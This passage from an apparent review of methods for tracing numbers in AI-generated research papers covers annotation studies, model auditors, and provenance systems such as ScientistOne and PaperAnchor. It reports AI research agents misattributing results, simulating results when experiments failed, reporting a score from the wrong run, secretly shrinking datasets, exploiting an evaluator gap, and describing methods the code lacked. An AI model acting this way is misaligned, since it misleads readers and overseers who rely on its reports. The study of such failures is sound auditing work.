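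The first annotator was less consistent over time, giving the same label to 15 of 20 earlier claims when relabelling them. All five changes moved towards wrong-source, so some claims counted as traceable may be unsupported, which would make the precision figures below a little too high. Both annotators also belonged to the team that built the program, but they couldn't see its verdicts, which limits how much that could bias them.

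### Are most unsupported numbers misattributed?

The wrong-source numbers fell into a few recurring patterns.

| Pattern | What the paper reported | What the matching entry recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity (closeness to a target) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity, 0.99920 |
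| Wrong aggregation | A mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control using raw inputs | An error of 0.1437 for a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 in a quantum computation | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

Of the six not-found numbers, some came from earlier publications, some probably came from calculations the agent never saved, and some had no apparent source.

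Wrong-source numbers made up 47 of the 53 unsupported claims, or 89%. The team had drawn about 40% of the sample from certified numbers to have enough of them to measure precision. To describe the papers as a whole, it therefore weighted each claim by how many numbers it represented. For example, if a paper has 100 eligible numbers, 20 of them certified, and the team labels 8 of the certified ones and 12 of the others, each certified claim counts as 20/8 = 2.5 numbers and each of the others as 80/12 ≈ 6.7. After weighting, about 81% of unsupported numbers were wrong-source.

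Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that unsupported numbers are typically misattributed rather than invented. The 81% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because annotators can easily give an invented number the wrong-source label. Even if the agents had invented every unsupported number, annotators might still have found most of them somewhere in the files, just as a plain search found 88% of the shifted numbers. The multiplier of 1.57 is probably an invented number that was labeled wrong-source, since the agent is unlikely to have copied it from a timer.

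The decoy test gives some evidence that the misattribution is real. An invented number should score no better than its ten decoys, which are slightly shifted copies of it, so it should beat all of them at most about one time in eleven. Of the 46 unsupported claims that the program did not certify, 9 (20%) beat all their decoys, roughly twice the expected maximum. This count leaves out the seven unsupported claims that the program certified, because the sample contains too many certified claims. Some of the nine may be round settings like 0.1000, which beat their decoys because few recorded values lie right beside them.

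The 81% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of misattribution. A better test would mix shifted numbers in with the real ones and count how often annotators label the shifted ones wrong-source.

### The program and Opus 5.5 on the same claims

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the text around each number and the same three entries. It had to choose one of the four labels and couldn't open any files.

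The strict version of the program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Those 78 were about half of the 158 traceable claims in the sample, or about a third after reweighting. Opus 5.5 found 95% of the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7.

The model falsely accepted 19 numbers, all from the wrong-source group. It accepted 40% of that group and none of the not-found numbers. Related values with similar names seem to mislead it.

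The fairest comparison uses the 129 results that played no part in tuning any method.

| Method | Accepted | Traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Program | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Program using sentence embeddings | 21 | 20 | 95% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Program and Opus 5.5 both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

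The recall figures in the table are unweighted, so the program's recall looks higher than it would across whole papers. Sentence embeddings, which represent the general meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers, worked poorly as a replacement for counting shared words. A single short label such as `std` may be all that distinguishes a standard deviation from a mean, and embeddings tend to miss that difference.

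Combining the program with Opus 5.5 worked well, because the model rejected five of the program's six wrong certifications and none of the 51 correct ones. Six errors are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is plausible, since the program counts shared words and the model reads the sentence, so they should make different mistakes.

The program found the evidence for Opus 5.5, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do if it had to search a project folder itself. The annotators started from the same three entries, which may have raised their agreement with the model. Opus 5.5 was also one of the nine agents in the benchmark, so it judged some numbers from its own papers.

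Some other models also tend to accept too much on other tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a verifier that had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% in another test but rejected 39.2% of correct responses.

Requiring a project to pass both a program and a model can also block sound work. Yang and colleagues tested 16 project folders, and OpenAI's Codex alone judged all of them correctly. When a warning from either Codex or the program was enough to block a folder, two of the nine sound folders failed. Yang and colleagues recommend giving the model the program's warnings about numbers as evidence, and blocking automatically only on the code checks, which raised no false alarms.

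### What the context score and the decoy test add

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured the separate effects of the context score, which counts shared words, and the decoy test. They used the 211 labelled results, along with numbers they had deliberately made wrong.

| Rule | Certified | Traceable | Precision | Deliberately wrong numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 71.7% |
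| Context score only | 103 | 95 | 92% | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 | 87% | 3.8% |
| Both | 85 | 78 | 92% | 1.3% |

Most of the protection against wrong-source numbers comes from the context score. Adding the decoy test removed 18 certifications, 17 of them correct, so on the labelled claims it lowered recall without improving precision. The decoy test helps against numbers that match something by coincidence, as the last column shows.

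Someone who trusts that an agent's numbers came from real runs, and only wants to know whether it mixed them up, could drop the decoy test and certify more of the paper. If there is a serious possibility that the agent invented numbers, the test is worth keeping even though less of the paper can be certified.

On the later sample, the strict version of the program found 34% of the traceable claims, with 95% precision. The two looser settings, which have no minimum context score, found 51% and 55%, but their precision was lower, at 88% and 89%, and they certified more of the deliberately wrong numbers, at 3.8% and 8.7%.

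### What the verdicts mean for 100 claims

At the reweighted rates from the later sample, the program would certify about 23 of 100 numerical claims in a paper. About 44 of the other 77 (57%) would also be traceable.

| | Traceable | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Not certified | 44 | 33 | 77 |

A reader who treated every uncertified number as false would catch 33 unsupported numbers and wrongly reject 44 good ones. In the development sample, 72% of the uncertified claims were traceable. At that rate, the reader would wrongly reject about 55 good numbers instead of 44.

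Opus 5.5 can shorten the list of 77 claims for a person to check. Among the uncertified claims in the 129-claim comparison, it accepted 40 of the 43 traceable ones and 10 of the 29 unsupported ones. At those rates, it would accept about 52 of the 77 and leave 25 for a person to check, 22 of them unsupported.

The shorter list would miss about 11 unsupported numbers, which would be among the 52 that the model accepted. That may be acceptable for a routine check, but for a result that matters, a person should look up the number even if the model has accepted it.

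### Certified shares by agent

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the strict version on every submission they could process. The table compares the results for 99 submissions with scores from the benchmark's own judge, GPT-6 Astra, which graded each submission against a list of integrity criteria. An agent's integrity score is the average percentage of those criteria that its checked submissions passed.

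| Agent's model | Submissions checked | Claims | Certified | Integrity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 113 | 75.6% | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 729 | 62.8% | 92.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 1,950 | 17.3% | 57.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 1,746 | 16.7% | 61.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 1,206 | 13.8% | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 3,301 | 11.5% | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 1,820 | 8.6% | 64.0 |
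| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 1,563 | 8.2% | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 2,149 | 7.8% | 67.3 |

The two OpenAI models are far ahead of the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this to more traceable numbers rather than to files that are easier for the program to read. Their evidence is that, in the labelled sample, the program certified 50% of Sol's traceable claims and 49% of those from all the other agents combined. But the sampling brought these two figures closer together, because the team aimed to draw about 40% of the sample from certified claims.

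The table implies that the program's recall varies between agents. The program certified 62.8% of Sol's numbers. If 92% of those certifications are right, as in the labelled sample, the program correctly certified about 58% of all Sol's numbers. It therefore found at least 58% of the traceable ones, well above its overall average of about a third. Some of the OpenAI models' lead probably comes from writing that the program can trace more easily.

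The same problem makes the result for Opus 5.5 hard to interpret. The judge rated it about as highly as Sol, but the program certified only 13.8% of Opus 5.5's numbers. File formats don't seem to be the cause, since 99% of the model's values appear somewhere in its result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked at only a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly, and that many of the model's other numbers are harder to trace. The judge had about 2.4 criteria on traceability per submission, and Opus 5.5 failed 14% of them, compared with 8% for Sol.

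Another possible explanation is that the program handles Opus 5.5's writing style badly. The program often misses a traceable number when a sentence contains several others, and Opus 5.5's checked papers had about 151 eligible numbers each, while Astra's had 28. The team read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified claims, which included some numbers missed in this way and some that Opus 5.5 had calculated while writing and never saved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that only a larger labelled sample of Opus 5.5's papers could distinguish between the two explanations.

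The comparison also leaves out many of the largest submissions. Besides those that ran out of time, 16 exceeded a 10-gigabyte storage limit. Only four of Astra's 15 submissions are included. The integrity scores also depend on the judge. When Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six.

### Tests of model auditors on other material

Few other studies compare a model's verdicts with human labels for individual numbers. The closest ones judge a larger unit or use cleaner evidence.

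*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three auditors, all using GPT-5.4, on 96 code repositories produced by an automated research system called AutoSOTA. Three Claude models proposed mismatches between report and code, and three of the researchers decided which were real. They confirmed at least one mismatch in 28 of the 96 repositories. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall for the part of the audit that doesn't run the code.

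| Auditor | Faulty repositories caught (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted version of Luo's auditor | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent, the team's own system | 23 | 16 |

ReAgent first turns the paper's claims into structured records, then looks for the code behind each one. This apparently reduced false alarms greatly, since the underlying model was the same. Its 78% accuracy is only modestly better than the 71% an auditor would get by approving everything. The test also provides little evidence about misreported numbers, because most of the faults concerned the method and only one repository had a hard-coded result.

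Rerunning the code couldn't replace this audit, because in eight repositories the code reproduced the reported number even though it didn't match the report. ReAgent caught seven of these eight mismatches by reading the code.

*RECLAIM* compared its auditor with human graders on 396 attempts to reproduce published results. Claude Sonnet 5 scored an F1 of 0.82 against the human labels when judging whether an attempt had succeeded. Only one person graded each attempt, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

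Accuracy on single claims can also overstate how often a model judges a whole table correctly. In *SciClaimEval* (2026), models checked claims against images of tables from papers. OpenAI's o4-mini had an F1 of 82.3% on the test set but judged both claims in a pair correctly only 65.6% of the time. That is close to 0.823 × 0.823, or 68%, so its errors on the two claims seem to have been roughly independent. If an auditor's errors were also independent and it judged 95% of numbers correctly, it would get all 20 numbers in a table right only 36% of the time.

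Reports by financial analyst agents can also contain numbers taken from the wrong source. *NumTrace* (2026) describes a method that records what each number is supposed to measure in the report, including the company, period and unit, and what it measures at its source. Comparing the two could show that a correct figure was reported for the wrong year. A similar record for AI-written papers would need to include the model, dataset, metric and seed.

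### Whether a second model helps

If one model accepts too many wrong-source numbers, a user might ask another model for a second opinion. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 Korean-language pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total.

In the main comparison, Claude reviewed every piece in a new session and found 56 of the planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found

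56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%.

Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 errors, or 42.7%. Claude plus GPT-5.4 found more, and the difference was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that using different models helped, since GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 145 errors for which Song could compare them, Claude plus GPT-5.4 found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

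Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to find the same errors. If their detections had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them. This overlap limits how much additional reviewers can contribute, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar result, that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

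Asking the same model to look again in the same conversation gave an F1 of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a single review in a new session. The audit should probably run in a different session from the one that wrote the paper, although Yang and colleagues found that giving Claude auditors the research agent's summary didn't change the majority verdict on any folder.

Using a different model can also introduce new false alarms. About 7% of the false positives from the other companies' models were claims that some feature or tool didn't exist, similar to the claim in the Agents4Science audit that GPT-5 didn't exist. This percentage is rough because Song sorted the claims by keyword and didn't check the sorting by hand.

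Song's results are only indirect evidence about tracing numbers. The reviewers had no experiment logs, and an automatic matcher scored their reviews, sometimes counting an error as found on the basis of the line number alone. The three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best run. Across all the runs, the mixed pairs still found more of the errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than pairs of Claude reviews did (30.0% to 42.7%).

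## Writing the paper from recorded results

An AI scientist system can record the source of each number as it writes the paper, so an auditor doesn't have to search for it. Several systems do this by attaching a link, a tag or a short piece of code to each number.

### Links from the text back to the code

An early example is data-to-paper, which Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues built at the Technion in Israel. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024), published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, describes the system. A user supplies a dataset, and ChatGPT models choose a hypothesis, write the analysis code and draft the paper.

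Before the model writes the results section, a program gives every number in the tables its own label. The model has to link each number it writes to one of these labels, and the program rejects the text if a link is missing or doesn't match.

If the model needs a number that isn't in a table, it writes a formula and the program does the arithmetic. The first AI Scientist calculated its 12.8% reduction while writing. In data-to-paper, the model would instead enter 100 × (0.989 − 0.862) / 0.989, with a link on each error value. The program prints the result in the text and lists the formula in an appendix. A reader can click from the number to the formula, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it.

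The model can also write "[unknown]" when a value is missing, which makes the program abandon the whole run. The agent in MLR-Bench had no such option when an experiment wouldn't run, and it often simulated the results.

Ifargan and colleagues checked the system's papers by hand. When the system chose its own research question, eight of ten papers had a correct analysis and only minor flaws in wording. The other two had serious errors of analysis or interpretation, although the tables matched the code's output in all ten. When the system had to repeat a published comparison of several machine-learning models, about 90% of its papers failed. With fewer models to compare, 10% to 20% failed.

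These results don't show whether the links prevent wrong numbers, because the system wrote all of those papers without links. The team produced only a few linked papers, as demonstrations. A link can also lead to the wrong value. For example, the model could report a test accuracy of 91.4% but link the number to the classifier's validation accuracy. The program would accept this, but a reader who followed the link would see the mistake.

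### Evidence tags in ScientistOne

In May 2026, a team at Google released a system that checks each claim in a paper against its source before finishing the paper. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system searches for a better program for a given task, scores each attempt with the task's own evaluator, and then, in several steps, writes a paper about the best one.

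| Step | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Conceive | A model drafts an outline and tags every factual claim with its source, such as a log line, a score file or an ablation result |
| Ground | A program checks that the sources exist, that the main score is the best run's score, and that each baseline has a source or is marked as an estimate |
| Critic | A model looks for contradictions, exaggeration and missing comparisons |
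| Resolve | A model corrects the outline and drops or softens unsupported claims |
| Compose | Models write the paper section by section, again naming a source for each number |
| Claim Verifier | The system compares every claim in the draft with its named source |
| Refinement | A model rewrites the flagged sentences, removes claims it can't support, and deletes the tags |

The system can repeat the grounding, criticism and correction once. If too few claims have support after that, it abandons the paper.

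A model can introduce new errors when it turns the outline into prose, so the Claim Verifier checks the claims against the logs. For each number, it looks for a close enough value on the cited log line or within three lines of it, allowing for differences in units, such as a percentage and a fraction. It automatically drops claims that the writer marked as having no source.

Meng and Pfister (2026) describe the last step differently in a later account from Google, *Science One Framework*. They write that the system restates an overreaching claim more cautiously instead of removing it, and they call the system an experimental prototype. Because the system deletes its tags, readers who have only the finished paper can't trace its numbers as they could in data-to-paper's linked papers.

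### Re-running the code behind 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other AI scientist systems on five problems from computer systems research, such as scheduling database transactions. Each system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers per problem, making 75 papers in all.

For the audit, the team extracted the main score from each paper and ran the submitted program five times on the official evaluator. A reported score passed if it was within 1% of the five-run average, or within three standard deviations if that was wider. The team excluded one problem because its score depends on hardware speed, so 12 papers per system remained. In a separate check, language models judged whether the code did what the paper described.

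| System | Scores that held up (of 12) | Methods that matched the code (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 | 14 |
| DeepScientist | 11 | 5 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 | 12 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 | 3 |

ScientistOne's twelve out of twelve is a good result, but the sample is small. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 100%, so the test can't distinguish ScientistOne from DeepScientist or AI-Researcher. The gap between ScientistOne and the bottom two systems is too large to be chance, but some of it comes from how the team ran the programs.

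### A score from the wrong run

One of AI Scientist-v2's papers was about Prism, the problem of distributing language models across graphics processors. The paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79 (higher is better).

Meng and colleagues found the 25.39 in a file summarizing the system's ablation experiments. It was the score of a run called "Ablate KVPR-Aware Initialization", which, judging by its name, tested the method without one of its components. AI Scientist-v2 works in four stages and runs the ablations last. Its writing model received summaries of all four stages and used a score from the ablations, but the submitted program came from an earlier stage.

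So the 25.39 was a wrong-source number: a real measurement, but of a different program. To prevent this kind of mistake, ScientistOne requires the main score to be the best run's score.

The auditors may have contributed to the mismatch. To use AI Scientist-v2 on these problems, they replaced its method of choosing the best program, and they didn't regenerate the papers afterwards. In all 15 runs, the new method chose a different program from the one the paper was based on. The auditors also describe the new method inconsistently, as considering only the first two stages in one place and all four in another. If it considered all four, the program that scored 25.39 should have won. The reported score doesn't belong to the submitted program, but an unmodified AI Scientist-v2 might have submitted a different program.

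Meng and colleagues found the same fault in three other AI Scientist-v2 papers and call it cherry-picking. But one of the three reported a score 4.7% lower than its program achieved, which looks more like confusion than cherry-picking.

### Mismatches that don't show a misreported number

A score can fail to reproduce even if it was copied correctly from the log into the paper. Several of the failures in the audit had causes other than copying errors.

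| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missing modules | Five AutoResearchClaw programs needed helper files that were absent from the re-run, so they crashed and received a default score |
| Different evaluators | AutoResearchClaw used a modified copy of one evaluator, which gave different scores for the same program |
| Different settings | Two AI Scientist-v2 programs skipped their tuning step because of a setting in the re-run, and one of them dropped from 26.26 to 22.34 |
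| Random noise | Scores on the scheduling problem varied by 2% to 3%, and one paper reported 3,311 where the re-runs averaged 3,214 |

These failures matter to someone who wants to reproduce the result, but they reveal little about whether the paper misreported its own records. The audit also didn't compare the other systems' papers with their logs.

Across all five problems, the team confirmed 13 cases in which the paper and the re-run gave different values for the same measure. Nine were within 5%, and the paper's value was consistently better. Honest copying could produce this pattern, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated.

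Other failures were clearly errors in the paper. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it had used its own internal measure. A DeepScientist paper presented a cost as a score to be maximized, so a worse result looked like an improvement. But one AutoResearchClaw paper disclosed its failure, reporting a score of 0.0 and explaining that its program hadn't worked with the evaluator.

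### What ScientistOne's log check measures

Only ScientistOne records a source for each number, so Meng and colleagues could run one more check on its 15 papers. They extracted 639 numerical claims and compared each with the log line cited in its tag. In 627 cases (98.1%), the two values were within 5% of each other.

Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors. For example, the program treated the "80GB" in a hardware description as a result and read the subscript in S_{k−1} as the number −1. The team checked by hand and found two to four real mismatches. Counting only those as failures would raise the share of matching claims to about 99%.

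That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Claim Verifier had already checked the numbers against their sources during writing, and the system had rewritten or removed the sentences that failed that check. A high score on nearly the same check afterwards mainly shows that this filtering worked. The team was also auditing its own system.

A tolerance of 5% is very wide for many results. If the classifier's paper reported a test accuracy of 91.4%, a log line with any accuracy from about 87% to 96% would pass. The paper could therefore give the validation accuracy of 91.4% as the test accuracy and still pass the check, even if the tag led to the correct line, which records 89.7%.

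The writing model also chooses the tag. If it confuses two experiments, it will probably cite the line for the wrong one, and the values will still match. The check doesn't compare what the cited value measures with what the sentence describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers in their sample had a matching value somewhere in the files, so this kind of error matters most.

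The log itself may also be wrong. It is a Markdown file, and Meng and colleagues say the agent developing the program maintains it. If that agent mistyped a score, the paper and the log would both contain the wrong value. Meng and Pfister say the system compiles the evaluator's raw output into a read-only record, which would prevent this if the tags point to that record.

ScientistOne's papers had faults that no comparison of numbers would reveal. One described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was an ordinary routing program that never called one. In another run, the submitted program exploited a gap in the evaluator by rearranging data in a way the task wasn't meant to allow. Only one of five model judges flagged this, so the audit didn't count the paper as a violation. The reported score held up when the program was re-run, because the program did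 achieve it.

A more convincing test of the tags would have outside annotators label a sample of the 639 claims without seeing them.

### Recalculating each number during writing

A tag only shows where to look for a number, whereas a few lines of code can recalculate it. PaperAnchor, Nguyen and Bagci's tool for Claude Code, includes the recalculation method they tested on finished drafts. For each number, the writing agent supplies code, called a recipe, which may not contain the printed number, round its result or rely on written notes. The recipe also has to use data files that existed before the writing began, so the agent can't create a file to support a number.

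A second experiment tested when the check should run. Nguyen and Bagci took 24 drafts in which every number had a correct recipe and planted 138 errors, most of which favoured the paper's own method. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a review.

| When the check ran | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Only if the agent called it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
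| Never, but a program refused some edits at random | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| At the end, as an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 by the auditor |
| After every edit, with a message to the agent | 0 | 8.7 |
| Before every edit, with bad edits refused | 0 | 19.9 |
| Not needed, because a program inserted each number | 0 | 7.8 |

Running the check automatically removed every planted error, while only offering it to Sonnet had almost no effect. Sending a message after each edit worked as well as refusing bad edits and took less than half as many turns. It also worked under instructions that the paper's main results must not become weaker. Sonnet still corrected the errors that made the results look better, and it never changed a recipe to fit a wrong number.

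The experiment was easier than real writing because every planted error already had a recipe that gave the right answer, so the agent only had to accept the correction. When an agent misunderstands what it is measuring, as with the 14 data series that should have been 12, the recipe will be wrong too.

The check also led agents to add fewer numbers when the reviewer asked for more analysis. Agents without the recipe rule added about 31 per paper, compared with 10 to 13 for agents that had to write recipes. Readers may lose some useful detail, but they also see fewer unchecked numbers.

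Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than 90% of automated reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. A system that revises its paper until the score stops rising would therefore gain little by correcting such errors.

### A crew of 30 agents

The same two researchers extended the idea to a whole paper in November 2026. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes 30 agents that turn a finished study into a paper, each with a narrow job such as writing recipes, drawing figures or checking citations. Programs draw the tables and figures from the recipes' values and rerun the recipes whenever a writer edits the text. One agent keeps a ledger of the claims the paper may make, with the evidence for each and how far it extends.

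Over five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors. The largest group concerned page layout, and others involved incomplete forms or inconsistent terms, so wrong numbers may have made up only a small share. The checks also raised eight false alarms.

A hand audit of finished papers gives a better idea of the benefit. Two people examined two papers by ScientistCrew and three by a single Claude Code agent that had the same kind of materials but none of the checks.

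| | ScientistCrew | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers checked | 260 | 358 |
| Wrong numbers | 0 | 1 |
| Claims that went beyond the evidence | 3 | 2 |
| Output tokens per paper | 2.6 to 3.4 million | 0.03 to 0.04 million |

The single agent made only one error, a p-value that couldn't be reproduced from the results, so the audit can't show any improvement from the recipes, which required about ninety times as much generated text. However, most of the studies were small and tidy, and a writer has more chances to confuse two runs when a project contains dozens of nearly identical ones.

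Most of the remaining errors were in the wording. One ScientistCrew paper stated that label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers. The numbers behind the claim were correct, but the study had tested only one kind of linear classifier, logistic regression. Nguyen and Bagci then required the ledger to list what the study had not tested, and their auditor caught four of the five overreaching claims in the same papers, up from three. They added this requirement after seeing those claims, so it still needs to be tested on other papers.

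### Records that make claims easier to check

Better records can make a paper easier to check without making it much more accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a system that specifies in advance which comparisons and files an experiment must produce. They then audited claims from this system and three others, including AI Scientist-v2, on three research problems. The claims were about sources, code or experimental results.

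With a fixed amount of effort, the auditor couldn't verify 7.2% of the claims from the paper's own system, compared with 42% to 59% for the other three systems. Confirmed mismatches were rare in all four, with 3 in 362 claims for the paper's system and 14 in 344 for the other three combined.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the claims that the auditor couldn't verify. Of the 172 such claims from the other systems, it found support for 113 and confirmed mismatches in 34, so most were true but hard to check. These judgments are uncertain, since human reviewers kept only 14 of the 20 automated labels they checked, partly because they found more evidence. Wang and colleagues were also testing their own system, which made different claims from the other systems.

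### Proposed traces and decision records

Yin and colleagues, who proposed the numeric checker described earlier, also suggest that each AI scientist system keep a trace, a permanent list of events in a standard format, but they haven't tested the idea. Every draft, program, log and claim would have its own identifier, and the list would show how each one came from the others.

If someone corrected a claim, the old entry would remain, so a reader could see what had changed. Private data could stay hidden, but the trace would still show that it existed.

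Two of their requirements address faults that auditors have found. The first would link each score to the program that produced it, which might have kept the ablation score of 25.39 separate from the submitted program. The second would require systems to record the candidates they rejected, so a reader could count the repeated training runs that the models in Epoch AI's test left out of their write-ups or barely mentioned.

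Yin and colleagues suggest testing the format by comparing how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims with and without it. They acknowledge that a trace could accurately record a bad measurement. How much detail to keep is also unclear, since an agent can produce thousands of minor files.

*Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes a similar record for each number, plot and table, including the code version, a fingerprint of the data and the random seed. A claim without such a record would fail an approval step. Changing the data would change the fingerprint, so the fingerprint could reveal that a system had secretly used a smaller dataset, as two systems in Luo's experiments did.

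### What conferences and journals ask for

Luo and colleagues recommended that venues require logs and code, but many current rules are about disclosing AI use. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, went further for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. It required people to write most of the text themselves and state how they had used AI.

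Agents4Science, a conference for AI-led research, asks human co-authors to document what they contributed. This helps establish who did the work, but an auditor can't use it to check the paper's numbers.

CAISc 2026, an online conference held in July, has a stricter rule for one track. Authors who submit a solution to a problem with an objectively checkable answer must include a file with the paper that a program can verify automatically. This can establish that the solution works, but the paper could still report the wrong score for it, as AI Scientist-v2's Prism paper did, unless someone compares the paper with the file.

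*AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, December 2026) points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes keeping a short record of those choices during the work. This record could help explain why a system dropped a dataset or changed a metric, but an auditor would still need the logs and result files to check the numbers.
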